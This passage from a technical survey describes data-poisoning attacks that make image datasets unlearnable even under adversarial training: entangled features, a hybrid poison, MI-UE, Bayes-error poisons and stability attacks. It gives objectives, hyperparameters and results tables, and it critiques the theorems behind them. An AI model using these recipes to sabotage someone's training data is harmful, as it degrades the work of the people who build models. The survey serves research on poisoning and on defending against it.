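| 32/255 | 34.50 | 32.53 | 29.38 | 27.83 |

With a search radius of 16/255, half the poison budget, the poison no longer lowers clean accuracy, but robust accuracy is still eight points lower. A radius of half the budget was also usually enough against the earlier poisons.

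The defender's best clean accuracy is still only 67.36% after training on the poisoned data, compared with 92.62% after training on clean data, and nearly all of that loss comes from having to train at 16/255. Theorem 1 does apply at 32/255, but a model trained at that radius classifies barely a third of clean pictures correctly even without poison. A large poison can therefore hurt a defender by forcing them to train at a radius that itself lowers accuracy. The larger noise is also more visible, although Wang and colleagues show samples in which the objects remain recognizable.

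At the usual poison budget of 8/255, inducing noise does not lower the clean accuracy of a defender who adversarially trains at 8/255. Wen (2024), in *(Un)Trustworthy Data in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured 86.76% clean accuracy after training on the poisoned data and 84.88% after training on clean data. A poisoner therefore needs a different approach when the two budgets are equal.

### Making classes overlap

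Wen and colleagues found a poison that works at equal budgets, which they call entangled features, or EntF. Most earlier poisons give each class a distinctive pattern, which makes the classes easier to tell apart than in clean data. Entangled features instead make pictures from different classes look alike to a robust model. Wen, whose dissertation gives the full account of this work, compares it with older attacks that flip labels. If pictures of both dogs and cats are labeled "dog", the label carries less information. Here the poisoner cannot change the labels, so they mix the pictures' features across classes instead.

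A classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and the last layer then picks a class from that vector. Write $h(x)$ for the feature vector that the source model computes just before its last layer. The centre of class $y$ is the average feature vector of its $n_y$ clean training pictures:

$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,y_i=y} h(x_i).$$

The push version moves each picture as far as possible from the centre of its own class:

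$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \big\|h(x_i+\delta_i) - \mu_{y_i}\big\|_2.$$

The pull version moves it towards the centre of the nearest other class, $y'_i$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \big\|h(x_i+\delta_i) - \mu_{y'_i}\big\|_2.$$

The code that Wen and colleagues released follows these definitions in order. It adversarially trains a source model at 4/255, computes the class centres, and then generates the perturbations at a budget of 8/255. Each perturbation takes 300 PGD steps of 0.4/255.

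The push version moves pictures without a set destination, but in a feature space with ten classes, a dog picture that leaves the dog region tends to land among pictures of other classes, which are moving too. Wen plotted the feature vectors in two dimensions and found that pictures from several classes overlapped. In the same kind of plot, earlier poisons, including inducing noise and robust error-minimizing noise, left the classes well separated.

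### The drop at equal budgets

With both budgets at 8/255, the push version lowered an adversarially trained ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.88% to 71.57%, a drop of 13.31 points. The pull version lowered it to 72.99%. None of the earlier poisons Wen tested at these budgets lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 points. A 2026 rerun by Zhu and colleagues found a drop of about nine points, still several times larger than 1.8.

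The defender would do as well by discarding a random 83% of the clean dataset and training on the rest. Losing 83% of the data sounds worse than losing 13 points of accuracy because the last few points on CIFAR-10 take a lot of data.

The poison also worked on harder datasets. Accuracy fell from 59.50% to 47.29% on CIFAR-100 and from 51.95% to 41.32% on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. It transferred well between architectures, unlike the robust unlearnable examples, which had hardly affected a DenseNet-121. Perturbations computed on a ResNet-18 lowered the clean accuracy of a DenseNet-121 from 87.22% to 74.35%, and that of a ResNet-34, a VGG-19 and a MobileNetV2 by between 11 and 14 points. Under standard training on ordinary poisons, accuracy often rises for a few epochs and then collapses, so stopping early can help a defender. With entangled features, accuracy rises steadily to a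 lower final level, and early stopping doesn't help.

Most of this effect comes from pushing pictures away from their own class on a robust source model, and the feature-space objective, which uses distances to class centres, makes it somewhat stronger. Wen also computed an ordinary untargeted error-maximizing poison on the same robust source model. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72.86%, almost as far as the push version did. The gap was wider on CIFAR-100 (50.45% against 47.29% for the push version) and TinyImageNet (45.47% against 41.32%).

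This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a fixed wrong class is necessary, but the budgets differ. A consistent false rule survives adversarial training when the poison budget is four times the training budget. When the budgets are equal, it doesn't survive, and its consistency only makes the poisoned classes easier to separate. In another test, Wen paired neighbouring classes and pulled each towards the other's centre. This lowered accuracy to 78.21%, about half the drop caused by the full method, probably because the images in each class all moved towards the same place and so mixed with only one other class.

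Wen also reversed the push objective, so that each picture moved closer to its own class centre. Accuracy rose to 88.72%, about four points higher than with training on clean data.

### Why the theorem still holds

By Theorem 1, a model's clean risk is at most its adversarial risk on the poisoned data. Entangled features lower clean accuracy at the budgets the theorem covers, which appears to contradict it.

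According to Wen, the conflict arises because the theorem's proof implicitly assumes that adversarial training can make the adversarial risk small, and entangled features break this assumption. The loss curves support the claim about entangled features, since the adversarial loss was higher on poisoned data than on clean data. But the proof doesn't need the assumption, because the inequality holds for every classifier, including one that fits the poisoned data badly. If the adversarial risk is high, the clean risk can also be high without violating the inequality, so the defender's guarantee is valid but weak.

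The bound was loose even without poison, and the drop is far smaller than the ceiling at twice the radius would allow.

As with robust unlearnable examples, the theorem rules out poisons that work at equal budgets by making the training data easy to fit robustly. This is why planted cues and fixed false rules fail. To lower accuracy on data the theorem covers, a poisoner has to make the poisoned data hard to fit, and can do so by making the classes overlap.

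### Features that become too weak to use

A high adversarial risk allows clean accuracy to be low but doesn't guarantee that it will be. For example, if a poisoner moved two classes towards each other symmetrically in one dimension, the best threshold would stay halfway between them. To lower clean accuracy, the poison has to make the defender choose a worse classifier, and the Gaussian example of Tao and colleagues can illustrate how. The following calculation applies the shrinkage rule to a new set of features and is not a result from a paper.

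Suppose the strong feature still has mean 1 and the noise still has standard deviation 1, but 4,000 other features have a mean of 0.03 each, and both budgets are 0.02. The 4,000 weak features are now robust because an adversary can shrink their means to 0.01 but cannot change their sign.

On clean data, adversarial training subtracts 0.02 from every mean. The strong feature gets a weight of 0.98 and the others get 0.01 each. The classifier classifies 96.9% of clean examples correctly.

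The poisoner now moves every feature 0.02 against the label, which brings the two classes closer together. The strong feature's mean falls to 0.98, and the mean of each of the other 4,000 features falls to 0.01. When the defender subtracts another 0.02, the strong feature keeps a weight of 0.96 and the others get zero. The classifier then uses only the strong feature, and its clean accuracy is 84.1%.

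| Training data | Mean of each of the 4,000 features | Standard training | Adversarial training at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.03 | 98.4 | 96.9 |
| Poisoned | 0.01 | 96.9 | 84.1 |

Theorem 1 holds throughout. The final classifier correctly classifies 83.1% of the poisoned data under the worst perturbation, so its clean accuracy must be at least 83.1%, which it is.

In general, a defender training on clean data keeps every feature whose mean exceeds $\epsilon_t$. After this poison, the defender keeps only those whose mean exceeds $\epsilon_p + \epsilon_t$. The damage comes from losing the features in between, which are robust enough to survive the training perturbation but not both perturbations together. A larger training budget makes matters worse because it raises the threshold for every feature. Standard training has no such threshold, so it keeps using the weakened features and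 loses only 1.5 points of accuracy.

The example is much simpler than a real attack, in which the poisoner has to choose changes to thousands of colour values at once, and one change can help with some features and hinder with others. But the same thing seems to happen in a network. A poisoned dog has moved part of the way towards cats, and the defender's inner search moves it further in the same direction. The search region also contains the clean original, but the model is trained to label the whole region "dog". The regions around some poisoned cats contain pictures with much the same robust features, so the model cannot fit both labels, and it learns to rely less on the features that distinguish the two animals.

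### Larger training budgets

Wen also varied the training budget against entangled features at three poison budgets. The figures are clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Poison budget | Training at 4/255 | Training at 8/255 | Training at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.31 | 84.88 | 73.78 |
| 4/255 | 84.37 | 79.25 | 69.35 |
| 8/255 | 75.39 | 71.57 | 63.73 |
| 16/255 | 50.27 | 60.29 | 53.03 |

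Against a poison of 8/255, doubling the training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers the defender's accuracy by eight points. At the larger budget, the poison still reduces accuracy by 10 points, and adversarial training lowers accuracy even without a poison. The smallest training budget in the table, 4/255, does best against the poisons of 4/255 and 8/255, even though the theorem gives no guarantee for it against the larger one. The usual advice to guess high when the poison budget is unknown is therefore wrong for this poison.

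Against the 16/255 poison, by contrast, the defender does best by training at 8/255, and training at 4/255 loses another ten points. Too small a training radius presumably leaves a false association in place, as with the other poisons, while too large a radius discards more of the useful features.

### Poisoning a share of the data

Inducing noise, like the older poisons, does little harm to an adversarially trained model when part of the data is clean. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 80% of CIFAR-10, adversarial training on the mixture reached 80.57% accuracy, compared with 73.98% on the clean 20% alone.

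Entangled features are more damaging in mixtures. Wen compared training on the mixture with training on its clean part alone, again with both budgets at 8/255.

| Share poisoned | Clean part alone | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.66 | 81.41 |
| 40% | 81.82 | 78.67 |
| 60% | 79.16 | 75.84 |
| 80% | 73.23 | 73.56 |

When up to 60% of the pictures are poisoned, deleting the poisoned ones would give the defender two or three points more accuracy than training on them. So this poison can spoil what the model learns from the clean pictures, which matters to a saboteur, who rarely controls a whole dataset. The effect is modest, however. Poisoning a fifth of the data lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, and 1.2 of those come from having a fifth fewer clean pictures.

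The poisoner doesn't need other people's pictures to find the class centres. When Wen computed the centres only from the pictures the poisoner controlled, accuracy was within half a point of the figures for the mixture.

### Defenses aimed at the overlap

Adding data augmentation to adversarial training doesn't help. Wen tried random noise, JPEG compression, greyscale conversion and three methods that cut up or blend training images. Random noise gave the highest accuracy, 71.88%, and greyscale conversion lowered accuracy to 68.67%.

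A defender who knows how the poison works might try to remove the pictures that overlap with other classes. Finding them requires a model whose feature space shows the overlap, but any model the defender trains on their own data is poisoned. Using such a model to remove overlapping pictures raised accuracy from 71.57% to 72.43% at best.

A better-informed defender could undo the push by moving every picture back towards the centre of its labelled class. This worked best of the defenses Wen designed, but it reached only 75.32% accuracy, nearly ten points below training on clean data. Using a model trained on CIFAR-100 instead, which the poisoner had not touched, gave 72.97%.

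The defender can also use the idea in adversarial training, by searching for the perturbation that moves a picture furthest from its class centre instead of the one with the highest loss. This variant reached 86.84% accuracy on clean data, better than ordinary adversarial training, but only 72.99% on poisoned data. Wen suspects that the class centres carry little information early in training, when the model has not yet learned much.

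The weak point in these tests is the outside model, a CIFAR-100 classifier. Wen argues correctly that a defender with a clean robust model for the same task would not need the poisoned data. But many defenders could use a large model that someone else trained on other images, and such a model might expose or reverse the overlap much better than a CIFAR-100 classifier.

### Standard training and the hybrid poison

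A much simpler defense is to skip adversarial training. When Zhu and colleagues used standard training on entangled features, a ResNet-18 reached 91.96% clean accuracy, compared with 94.45% when trained on clean data. Because the source model is robust, the poisoner puts the whole budget into robust features. The non-robust features still predict the label, so standard training uses them.

Wen varied the radius at which the poisoner trained the source model. As the radius rose from zero, the poison became stronger against adversarial training and weaker against standard training. Any source radius between 2/255 and 8/255 worked well against adversarial training. With a standard source model, the same push objective drove a standard defender's accuracy down to about 10%, no better than guessing. Perturbations from a standard source model resemble random noise, while those from a robust one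 follow the content of the picture.

To close the escape route, Wen built a hybrid poison that pushes each picture away from its class centre in several feature spaces at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \big\|h_0(x_i+\delta_i) - \mu^0_{y_i}\big\|_2 \;+\; \sum_{k} \lambda_k \big\|h_k(x_i+\delta_i) - \mu^k_{y_i}\big\|_2.$$

Here $h_0$ gives the features of a standard source model, and the $h_k$ give those of two robust source models, trained at 2/255 and 4/255. The weights $\lambda_k$ set how much each robust model contributes.

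Averaging two finished perturbations, one from a standard source model and one from a robust one, is simpler than the joint objective but weaker. Where the two move a colour value in opposite directions, they cancel in the average. At a poison budget of 8/255, averaging left a standard defender with 22.86% accuracy and a defender who trained adversarially at 8/255 with 77.19%. The joint objective left them with about 12% and 74.30%.

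The next table gives clean accuracy in percent for a defender who can choose the training budget, with all poisons at 8/255. A training budget of zero means standard training. The hybrid error-maximizing poison uses the same mixture of source models with the ordinary loss.

| Poison | 0 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Best for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59 | 90.31 | 84.88 | 73.78 | 94.59 |
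| Error-minimizing | 25.69 | 90.47 | 84.91 | 79.81 | 90.47 |
| Error-maximizing | 9.91 | 88.98 | 83.11 | 71.31 | 88.98 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 25.59 | 46.57 | 84.21 | 85.76 | 85.76 |
| Inducing noise | 77.31 | 90.08 | 86.76 | 72.16 | 90.08 |
| Hybrid error-maximizing | 4.16 | 82.74 | 78.65 | 67.17 | 82.74 |
| Hybrid entangled features | 12.93 | 76.55 | 74.30 | 65.75 | 76.55 |

The last column matters most to a defender who has some clean pictures for validation and can compare the results. The older poisons lower such a defender's accuracy by four to nine points. The hybrid version of entangled features lowers it by 18 points, and is only one to three points weaker against adversarial training than the plain push version.

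With robust error-minimizing noise at 16/255, the defender oddly does 12 points better on poisoned data than on clean data. The same thing happens with strengthened features in the Gaussian example, because the poison adds a margin that the defender's search then removes.

A defender might do better than 76.55%, because Wen tried only three nonzero training budgets, none below 4/255. Error-maximizing poisons lose most of their power at 1/255 or 2/255, and the robust part of the hybrid hurts the defender less when the training budget is small. The poisoner uses a source model at 2/255 to guard against small budgets, but a defender who searched that range more finely might still find a better compromise.

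## Poisons that collapse features, and all the poisons under one test

Wen's hybrid poison needs three source models, two of them adversarially trained, to do damage at every training budget. Mutual information unlearnable examples (MI-UE), a poison from Zhu and colleagues, works across nearly the same range with one ordinary source model. They developed it while trying to explain why availability poisons work.

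### Information shared by clean and poisoned pictures

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another:

$$I(Z, Z') = H(Z') - H(Z' \mid Z).$$

The entropy $H(Z')$ measures how uncertain the value of $Z'$ is, and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains once you know $Z$. If $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent, knowing $Z$ doesn't reduce the uncertainty about $Z'$, so their mutual information is zero.

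A network trained on the poisoned data computes the feature vector $Z$ from a clean picture and $Z'$ from its poisoned copy. If $Z$ and $Z'$ share little information, what the network learned from poisoned pictures of dogs helps little with clean ones. Zhu and colleagues claim that every effective poison lowers this shared information.

Estimates of mutual information between vectors with hundreds of entries are unreliable, so they used a substitute called sliced mutual information. For each class, they projected the clean vectors onto one random direction and the poisoned vectors onto another, used histograms to estimate the mutual information between the resulting numbers, and averaged over 2,000 such pairs of directions. They then averaged the results across classes.

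On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the estimate was 0.712 without poison and 0.675 with random noise. It was between 0.562 and 0.640 for eight earlier poisons, and 0.497 for MI-UE. Zhu and colleagues ranked the ten altered datasets by how much each reduced accuracy and by how much each reduced information, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.78 between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

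That figure somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Random noise comes last in both rankings, as any theory would predict, and MI-UE, which was designed to lower this quantity, comes first in both. For the eight earlier poisons alone, the correlation is 0.57. With only eight items, chance gives a value at least that high between 5% and 10% of the time. The autoregressive poison, which adds simple repeating signals that convolutional networks pick up easily, removed the most information of the eight but did less damage than four of the others.

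Linear separability, the older explanation, correlates less with lost accuracy than the information measure does. Across nine poisons, including MI-UE, Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.03 for the separability of the noise alone and 0.28 for that of the poisoned pictures. The information measure's correlation on the same nine is 0.70.

Their results under adversarial training fit the theory less well. Error-minimizing noise lowered the information estimate by 0.072 under standard training and by 0.073 under adversarial training at 8/255, but accuracy fell by 70 points under standard training and by only half a point under adversarial training. Random noise lowers the estimate more under adversarial training, which explains part of this difference, but a given loss of information clearly doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of accuracy.

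It is also unclear whether low mutual information causes low accuracy or the reverse. The features come from a network that the poison has already ruined, and a network that cannot recognize clean dogs will probably compute features for them that are mostly unrelated to those of poisoned dogs. A better test is to change the mutual information and see whether accuracy changes too. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty on mutual information to two older poisons. Accuracy after standard training fell from 24.17% to 15.62% for error-minimizing noise and from 11.21% to 10.01% for the error-maximizing poison. This supports the theory, although the penalty may also have changed the noise in other ways.

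### From shared information to the spread of a class

A poisoner can't easily minimize mutual information directly, because the estimates are too poor to optimize against. Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for something simpler that bounds it. Suppose that the feature vectors of the poisoned pictures in class $y$ roughly follow a multidimensional bell curve with covariance $\Sigma_y$. The determinant $\det\Sigma_y$ measures how much space this cloud of vectors takes up. Their theorem bounds the shared information by

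$$I(Z,Z') \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_y\big[\log\det\Sigma_y\big] + \tfrac{d}{2}\log(2\pi e) - H(Z' \mid Z) + \mathbb{E}_y\big[C_y\big]\sqrt{\kappa},$$

where $d$ is the length of the feature vector and $\kappa$, which must be below 1, measures how far the features depart from the bell curve. The published statement adds $H(Z' \mid Z)$ where the proof subtracts it. The subtraction is right, since it comes from the definition of mutual information.

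If everything else stays fixed, reducing the spread of each class's features lowers the bound. The theorem needs two assumptions for this, one of which is that the features within each class are close to a bell curve. Zhu and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that normalization layers tend to produce features of roughly that shape. But the factor $C_y$ grows with the largest absolute logarithm of the feature density, so it is infinite if the density comes arbitrarily close to zero, as a bell curve does far from its centre. The bound is therefore informative only if the features stay in a limited region.

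Zhu and colleagues' other assumption is that $H(Z' \mid Z)$ is constant once the poisoning method and the training algorithm are fixed. This is hard to accept, because the poisoner lowers $\Sigma_y$ by changing the poisoned pictures, and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ depends on those same pictures.

A one-dimensional example, not from the paper, shows the problem. Suppose that within one class the clean feature $Z$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and the poisoned feature is $Z' = c\,(Z + N)$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The mutual information is then $\tfrac12\ln 2 \approx 0.35$ for any nonzero $c$. If the poisoner reduces $c$ from 1 to 0.1, the variance of $Z'$ falls a hundredfold, but $H(Z')$ and $H(Z' \mid Z)$ fall by the same amount, so the mutual information doesn't change. To reduce it, the poisoner has to make $Z'$ depend less on $Z$, for example by giving every poisoned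 dog the same feature vector.

Another theorem in the paper assumes that the poisoned features are the clean features plus independent Gaussian noise. It gives an upper bound on clean risk that rises as the shared information falls. A higher bound allows more damage but doesn't guarantee it, and the same is true in Theorem 1 when a poisoner raises the adversarial risk. Both theorems are best read as motivation for the poison, and experiments have to show whether it works.

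### How the poison pulls a class together

MI-UE perturbs pictures so that those of one class get nearly the same features and those of different classes get different ones. Let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of pictures $j$ and $k$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. For picture $j$ in a batch of 512, the loss is

$$L_j = \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{k:\,y_k \ne y_j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}{\sum_{k:\,y_k = y_j} e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}\right) + \zeta \log\!\Big(1 + \sum_k \|g_j - g_k\|_2\Big),$$

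with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\zeta = 0.1$, where $g_j$ is the feature vector of picture $j$. The poisoner lowers the fraction by making dogs more similar to other dogs and less similar to cats. Because $\tau$ is small, raising a pair's similarity by 0.1 multiplies its term by about 2.7. Comparing directions also avoids a difficulty with plain distances, which a normalization layer can undo by rescaling the features.

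The term with $\zeta$, which shortens the distances between feature vectors, contributes very little. Standard training on the poisoned CIFAR-10 gave 10.09% accuracy without this term and 9.95% with the full loss. Removing the similarity term instead raised accuracy to 51.65%.

As with error-minimizing noise, the optimization has two levels:

$$\min_\delta \; L_{\mathrm{MI}}\big(x+\delta, y;\, \theta^*(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\delta) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\mathrm{CE}}(x+\delta, y; \theta).$$

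$L_{\mathrm{MI}}$ is the loss above and $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is ordinary cross-entropy. In each of 100 rounds, the poisoner trains a ResNet-18 source model on the current poisoned images. The poisoner then takes ten PGD steps of 0.2/255 on each batch to lower $L_{\mathrm{MI}}$, and clips the perturbations to 8/255. This takes about 3.6 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and about 45 hours for 100 classes of ImageNet.

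Retraining the source model matters. When Wen pulled pictures towards their own class, the defender's accuracy rose, presumably because the source model was a fixed network trained on clean pictures, so the pull strengthened real features of dogs. The source model in MI-UE is trained only on poisoned pictures, so it can learn to associate "dog" mostly with the noise, which the poisoner then strengthens.

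This procedure doesn't simulate adversarial training. That is surprising because, in the ablation in *Stable Unlearnable Example*, protection vanished when the source model wasn't trained against worst-case perturbations. The mutual information argument doesn't explain the difference, because it doesn't involve the defender's search. Perhaps the similarity loss leaves a stronger cue. Error-minimizing noise is usually optimized only until the source model classifies 99% of the poisoned pictures correctly, while MI-UE keeps pulling each class's features together for all 100 rounds.

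### Ten poisons at five training budgets

Zhu and colleagues then ran the widest comparison of poisons under adversarial training described here so far. They poisoned all of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and trained a ResNet-18 on it at five training budgets, from zero (standard training) to 8/255. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Poison | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
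| None | 94.45 | 91.95 | 89.77 | 87.54 | 85.10 |
| Error-minimizing | 24.17 | 52.81 | 84.29 | 85.42 | 84.57 |
| Error-maximizing | 11.21 | 22.48 | 88.14 | 85.48 | 82.70 |
| NTGA | 23.11 | 87.87 | 88.36 | 86.27 | 84.22 |
| Autoregressive | 17.41 | 92.45 | 89.81 | 87.09 | 84.54 |
| Transferable | 11.25 | 91.70 | 89.29 | 86.07 | 84.10 |
| Game-theoretic | 12.04 | 17.66 | 71.21 | 86.54 | 84.37 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 22.94 | 30.64 | 39.45 | 81.91 | 85.99 |
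| Stable error-minimizing | 14.78 | 19.41 | 29.77 | 86.82 | 85.99 |
| Entangled features | 91.96 | 81.38 | 77.95 | 76.84 | 75.72 |
| MI-UE | 9.95 | 17.39 | 31.79 | 45.55 | 70.56 |

The transferable poison is designed to remain effective under self-supervised as well as ordinary training. Li and colleagues describe the game-theoretic poison as the equilibrium solution to a game between poisoner and defender.

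When the defender trains at 8/255, eight of the ten poisons leave accuracy between 82.7% and 86.0%, within 2.4 points of the clean baseline. Only entangled features and MI-UE do serious damage, lowering accuracy to 75.72% and 70.56%. The autoregressive and transferable poisons are among the weakest against this defense. They bring accuracy under standard training close to chance, but adversarial training at 2/255 removes practically all of their effect.

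At 4/255 and below, MI-UE does about as well as the stable noise, but it keeps working at 6/255, where the stable noise has lost nearly all its effect.

Entangled features lower the defender's accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every nonzero training budget in Zhu and colleagues' table, and only standard training is unaffected. These results don't support their description of the poison as ineffective at small budgets.

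A defender with some clean pictures for validation could try all five budgets and keep the best model. Against the nine older poisons, that model is two to nine points below 94.45%. Against MI-UE it is 24 points below, at 70.56%. Wen's hybrid poison, which was tested in a different laboratory and isn't in this comparison, lowered such a defender's accuracy by 18 points. Accuracy against MI-UE was still rising quickly at 8/255, so a budget of 10/255 or 12/255 might recover more. The gain would be limited, because adversarial training on clean data at 16/255 reached only 73.78% in Wen's experiments.

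### The break just below equal budgets

Against MI-UE, reducing the training budget from 8/255 to 6/255 lowers the defender's accuracy by 25 points. Theorem 1 allows such a drop, because a defender who trains at 6/255 can no longer be sure of reaching the clean originals. Similarly, in the linear formula for robust unlearnable examples, the strength of a planted cue is zero when the training and poisoning budgets are equal and positive when the training budget is smaller.

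MI-UE is unusual because it becomes effective almost as soon as a gap opens between the budgets, while most poisons need a much wider gap to do serious damage.

The poison lowers accuracy by 14.5 points at 8/255, which needs another explanation because the planted cue should have cancelled. The poison may make the training pictures hard to classify robustly, as entangled features do, or it may widen the gap between training and test pictures. Theorem 1 allows a loss this large, since even on clean training pictures, adversarially trained networks can classify as few as 70% correctly under attack.

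### How far to trust the figures

Zhu and colleagues, who made these measurements, also designed one of the ten poisons, and some of their results disagree with earlier work. At a training budget of 2/255, they measured 22.48% accuracy under the error-maximizing poison, while Fu and colleagues measured 90.53% under the class-targeted version. Zhu and colleagues may have used the untargeted version, but a 68-point difference is large even so. For error-minimizing noise at the same budget, Zhu and colleagues measured 52.81% and Fu and colleagues 71.43%. Details of the set-up seem to matter most at small training budgets, so the 2/255 column deserves the least weight.

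At 8/255 the groups agree better, except on entangled features, where Wen and colleagues reported a drop of 13.31 points and Zhu and colleagues found 9.38. Zhu's drop is also smaller at 4/255, at 11.8 points compared with Wen's 14.9.

The training schedule probably doesn't explain the difference between Zhu's results and Wen's. Zhu and colleagues trained adversarially for 100 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epochs 40 and 80. Without poison, their set-up gives almost the same accuracy as Wen's, 85.10% against 84.88%. Stopping somewhat earlier or later should also make little difference, since Wen saw no late collapse with entangled features.

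The poison itself may differ instead. Zhu and colleagues don't state whether they ran the push or the pull version. Wen measured a drop of 11.89 points for the pull version, which would account for a little over a third of the discrepancy. The source models may also differ, since the poisoner chooses how robust to make them, though Wen found that any training radius from 2/255 to 8/255 worked well. None of this is conclusive, and the safest reading is that entangled features lower the defender's accuracy by 9 to 13 points at equal budgets.

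The baseline can also vary with the training set-up. Three groups besides Zhu's measured adversarial training on clean CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and got within a third of a point of 85%, but Liu and colleagues got 80.59%. A poison's effect is therefore meaningful only when compared with a clean baseline from the same group, with the same training budget.

### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to make the classes themselves harder to tell apart. The Bayes error of a distribution is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

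$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_c\, p(y=c \mid x)\Big].$$

If a blurry picture has a 70% chance of being a dog and a 30% chance of being a cat, the best answer is "dog", which is wrong 30% of the time however much the model is trained.

The poisoner has only a finite set of pictures, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the probabilities from neighbours. For each picture they add up its similarity to the other pictures of each class and divide by its total similarity to all of them:

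$$\hat p(c \mid x_i) = \frac{\sum_{j\ne i:\; y_j = c} s(x_j, x_i)}{\sum_{j \ne i} s(x_j, x_i)}.$$

The similarity $s$ falls off with distance, and for photos they measure distance between the feature vectors of a ResNet-18. The poisoner then looks for the perturbations that maximize the estimated Bayes error:

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big(1 - \max_c\, \hat p(c \mid x_i + \delta_i)\Big).$$

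Suppose a dog picture has similarity 0.9 to each of two other dogs and 0.6 to one cat. Its estimated probability of being a dog is 1.8/2.4, or 75%, so it contributes 0.25 to the sum. If the poisoner changes the similarities to 0.6 for each dog and 0.9 for the cat, the probability falls to 57% and the contribution rises to 0.43. If the poisoner lowers the dog similarities further, to 0.1, the estimated probability of being a cat is 82% and the contribution is only 0.18. The poisoner therefore does best by moving the picture to the border between classes, whereas an error-maximizing poison would push it as deep into the wrong class as the budget allows.

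Zhang and colleagues maximize the estimated Bayes error by projected gradient ascent and prove that, with small enough steps, it never ends up lower than it started. This guarantee is much weaker than the word "provably" in their title suggests.

- It allows the estimate to stay the same, so a poison that changes nothing would satisfy it.
- The proof has a gap. It needs the gradient of the objective to change smoothly, but the gradient jumps wherever the most likely class changes, and those borders are where the method sends the pictures. A poisoner could repair this by keeping the best perturbations found along the way.
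- The estimate depends on one network's features. Zhang and colleagues prove that it converges to the true Bayes error as the dataset grows, but one term in their error bound is proportional to $1/(\sqrt{n}\,\sigma^{d/2})$, where $\sigma$ is the distance scale of the similarity function. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, halving $\sigma$ multiplies that term by $2^{256}$.

A more basic problem is that the Bayes error of the poisoned data limits accuracy on poisoned pictures, but the defender cares about accuracy on clean ones. For example, moving two classes symmetrically towards each other would raise the Bayes error without shifting the best threshold between them.

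The experiments support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10 with a poison budget of 8/255, the estimated Bayes error rose from 5.65% to 24.53%, so an ideal classifier could still get about three quarters of the poisoned pictures right. Yet a ResNet-18 trained normally on them reached only 28.12% accuracy on clean test pictures, compared with 95.12% after training on clean data. Most of that drop must come from something other than the rise in unavoidable error, perhaps from the familiar kind of false cues.

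The most striking result comes from mixing clean and poisoned data. Standard training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimizing noise raised accuracy to 92.51%, while adding it with the Bayes-error poison lowered it to 69.68%. In comparable mixtures, entangled features lowered an adversarially trained defender's accuracy by only two or three points. If other groups can reproduce the 21-point drop, this poison would be far more useful than the others to a saboteur who controls only part of a dataset.

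A model adversarially trained on the fully poisoned data reached 74.5% accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 21.5% lower than training on the original examples. Their baseline is standard training on clean data, which reached 95.12%, so the drop includes the accuracy lost to adversarial training even without poison. Like the other drops they state, the 21.5% is relative, and the absolute difference is 20.6 points.

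The Bayes-error paper gives no clean baseline for adversarial training and doesn't state the training budget for this test, so the poison's effect has to be estimated using other laboratories' baselines. If the models were trained at 8/255, the drop is roughly 10 points from the usual baseline of about 85%, or 6 points from the lower baseline of Liu and colleagues. If they were trained at 4/255, where most groups get about 90% on clean data, the drop is closer to 15 points. The middle estimate of 10 points would put the Bayes-error poison level with entangled features and a few points behind MI-UE.

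## Poisons that attack robustness while accuracy looks fine

Most of the experiments so far measured clean accuracy, but people usually use adversarial training to gain robustness at test time. In 2022, Tao and colleagues noted that hardly anyone had checked whether adversarial training on poisoned data still provides this robustness. They found a poison that removes much of it while raising clean accuracy above normal.

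### Stability attacks

They call this a stability attack. The poisoner wants

$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta(\delta), x+\xi, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta(\delta)$ is the model that the defender trains on the poisoned pictures, and $\xi$ is the perturbation that an attacker adds to a new picture at test time. Without the inner maximum, this is the ordinary availability objective.

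The attack only makes sense against adversarial training, because a ResNet-18 trained normally on clean CIFAR-10 already has 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Tao and colleagues suggest the attacker could be an organization that releases data for outside review but doesn't want competitors to build robust models with it.

Inducing noise also destroys robustness, but with a poison budget four times the training budget. Tao and colleagues set both budgets to 8/255, where Theorem 1 protects clean accuracy but not robust accuracy. If a colour value in a training picture is 120 and the poisoner raises it to 128, a defender who trains at 8/255 searches from 120 to 136, which includes the clean value. But a model that is robust around the clean picture has to handle every value from 112 to 128, and the search misses 112 to 119.

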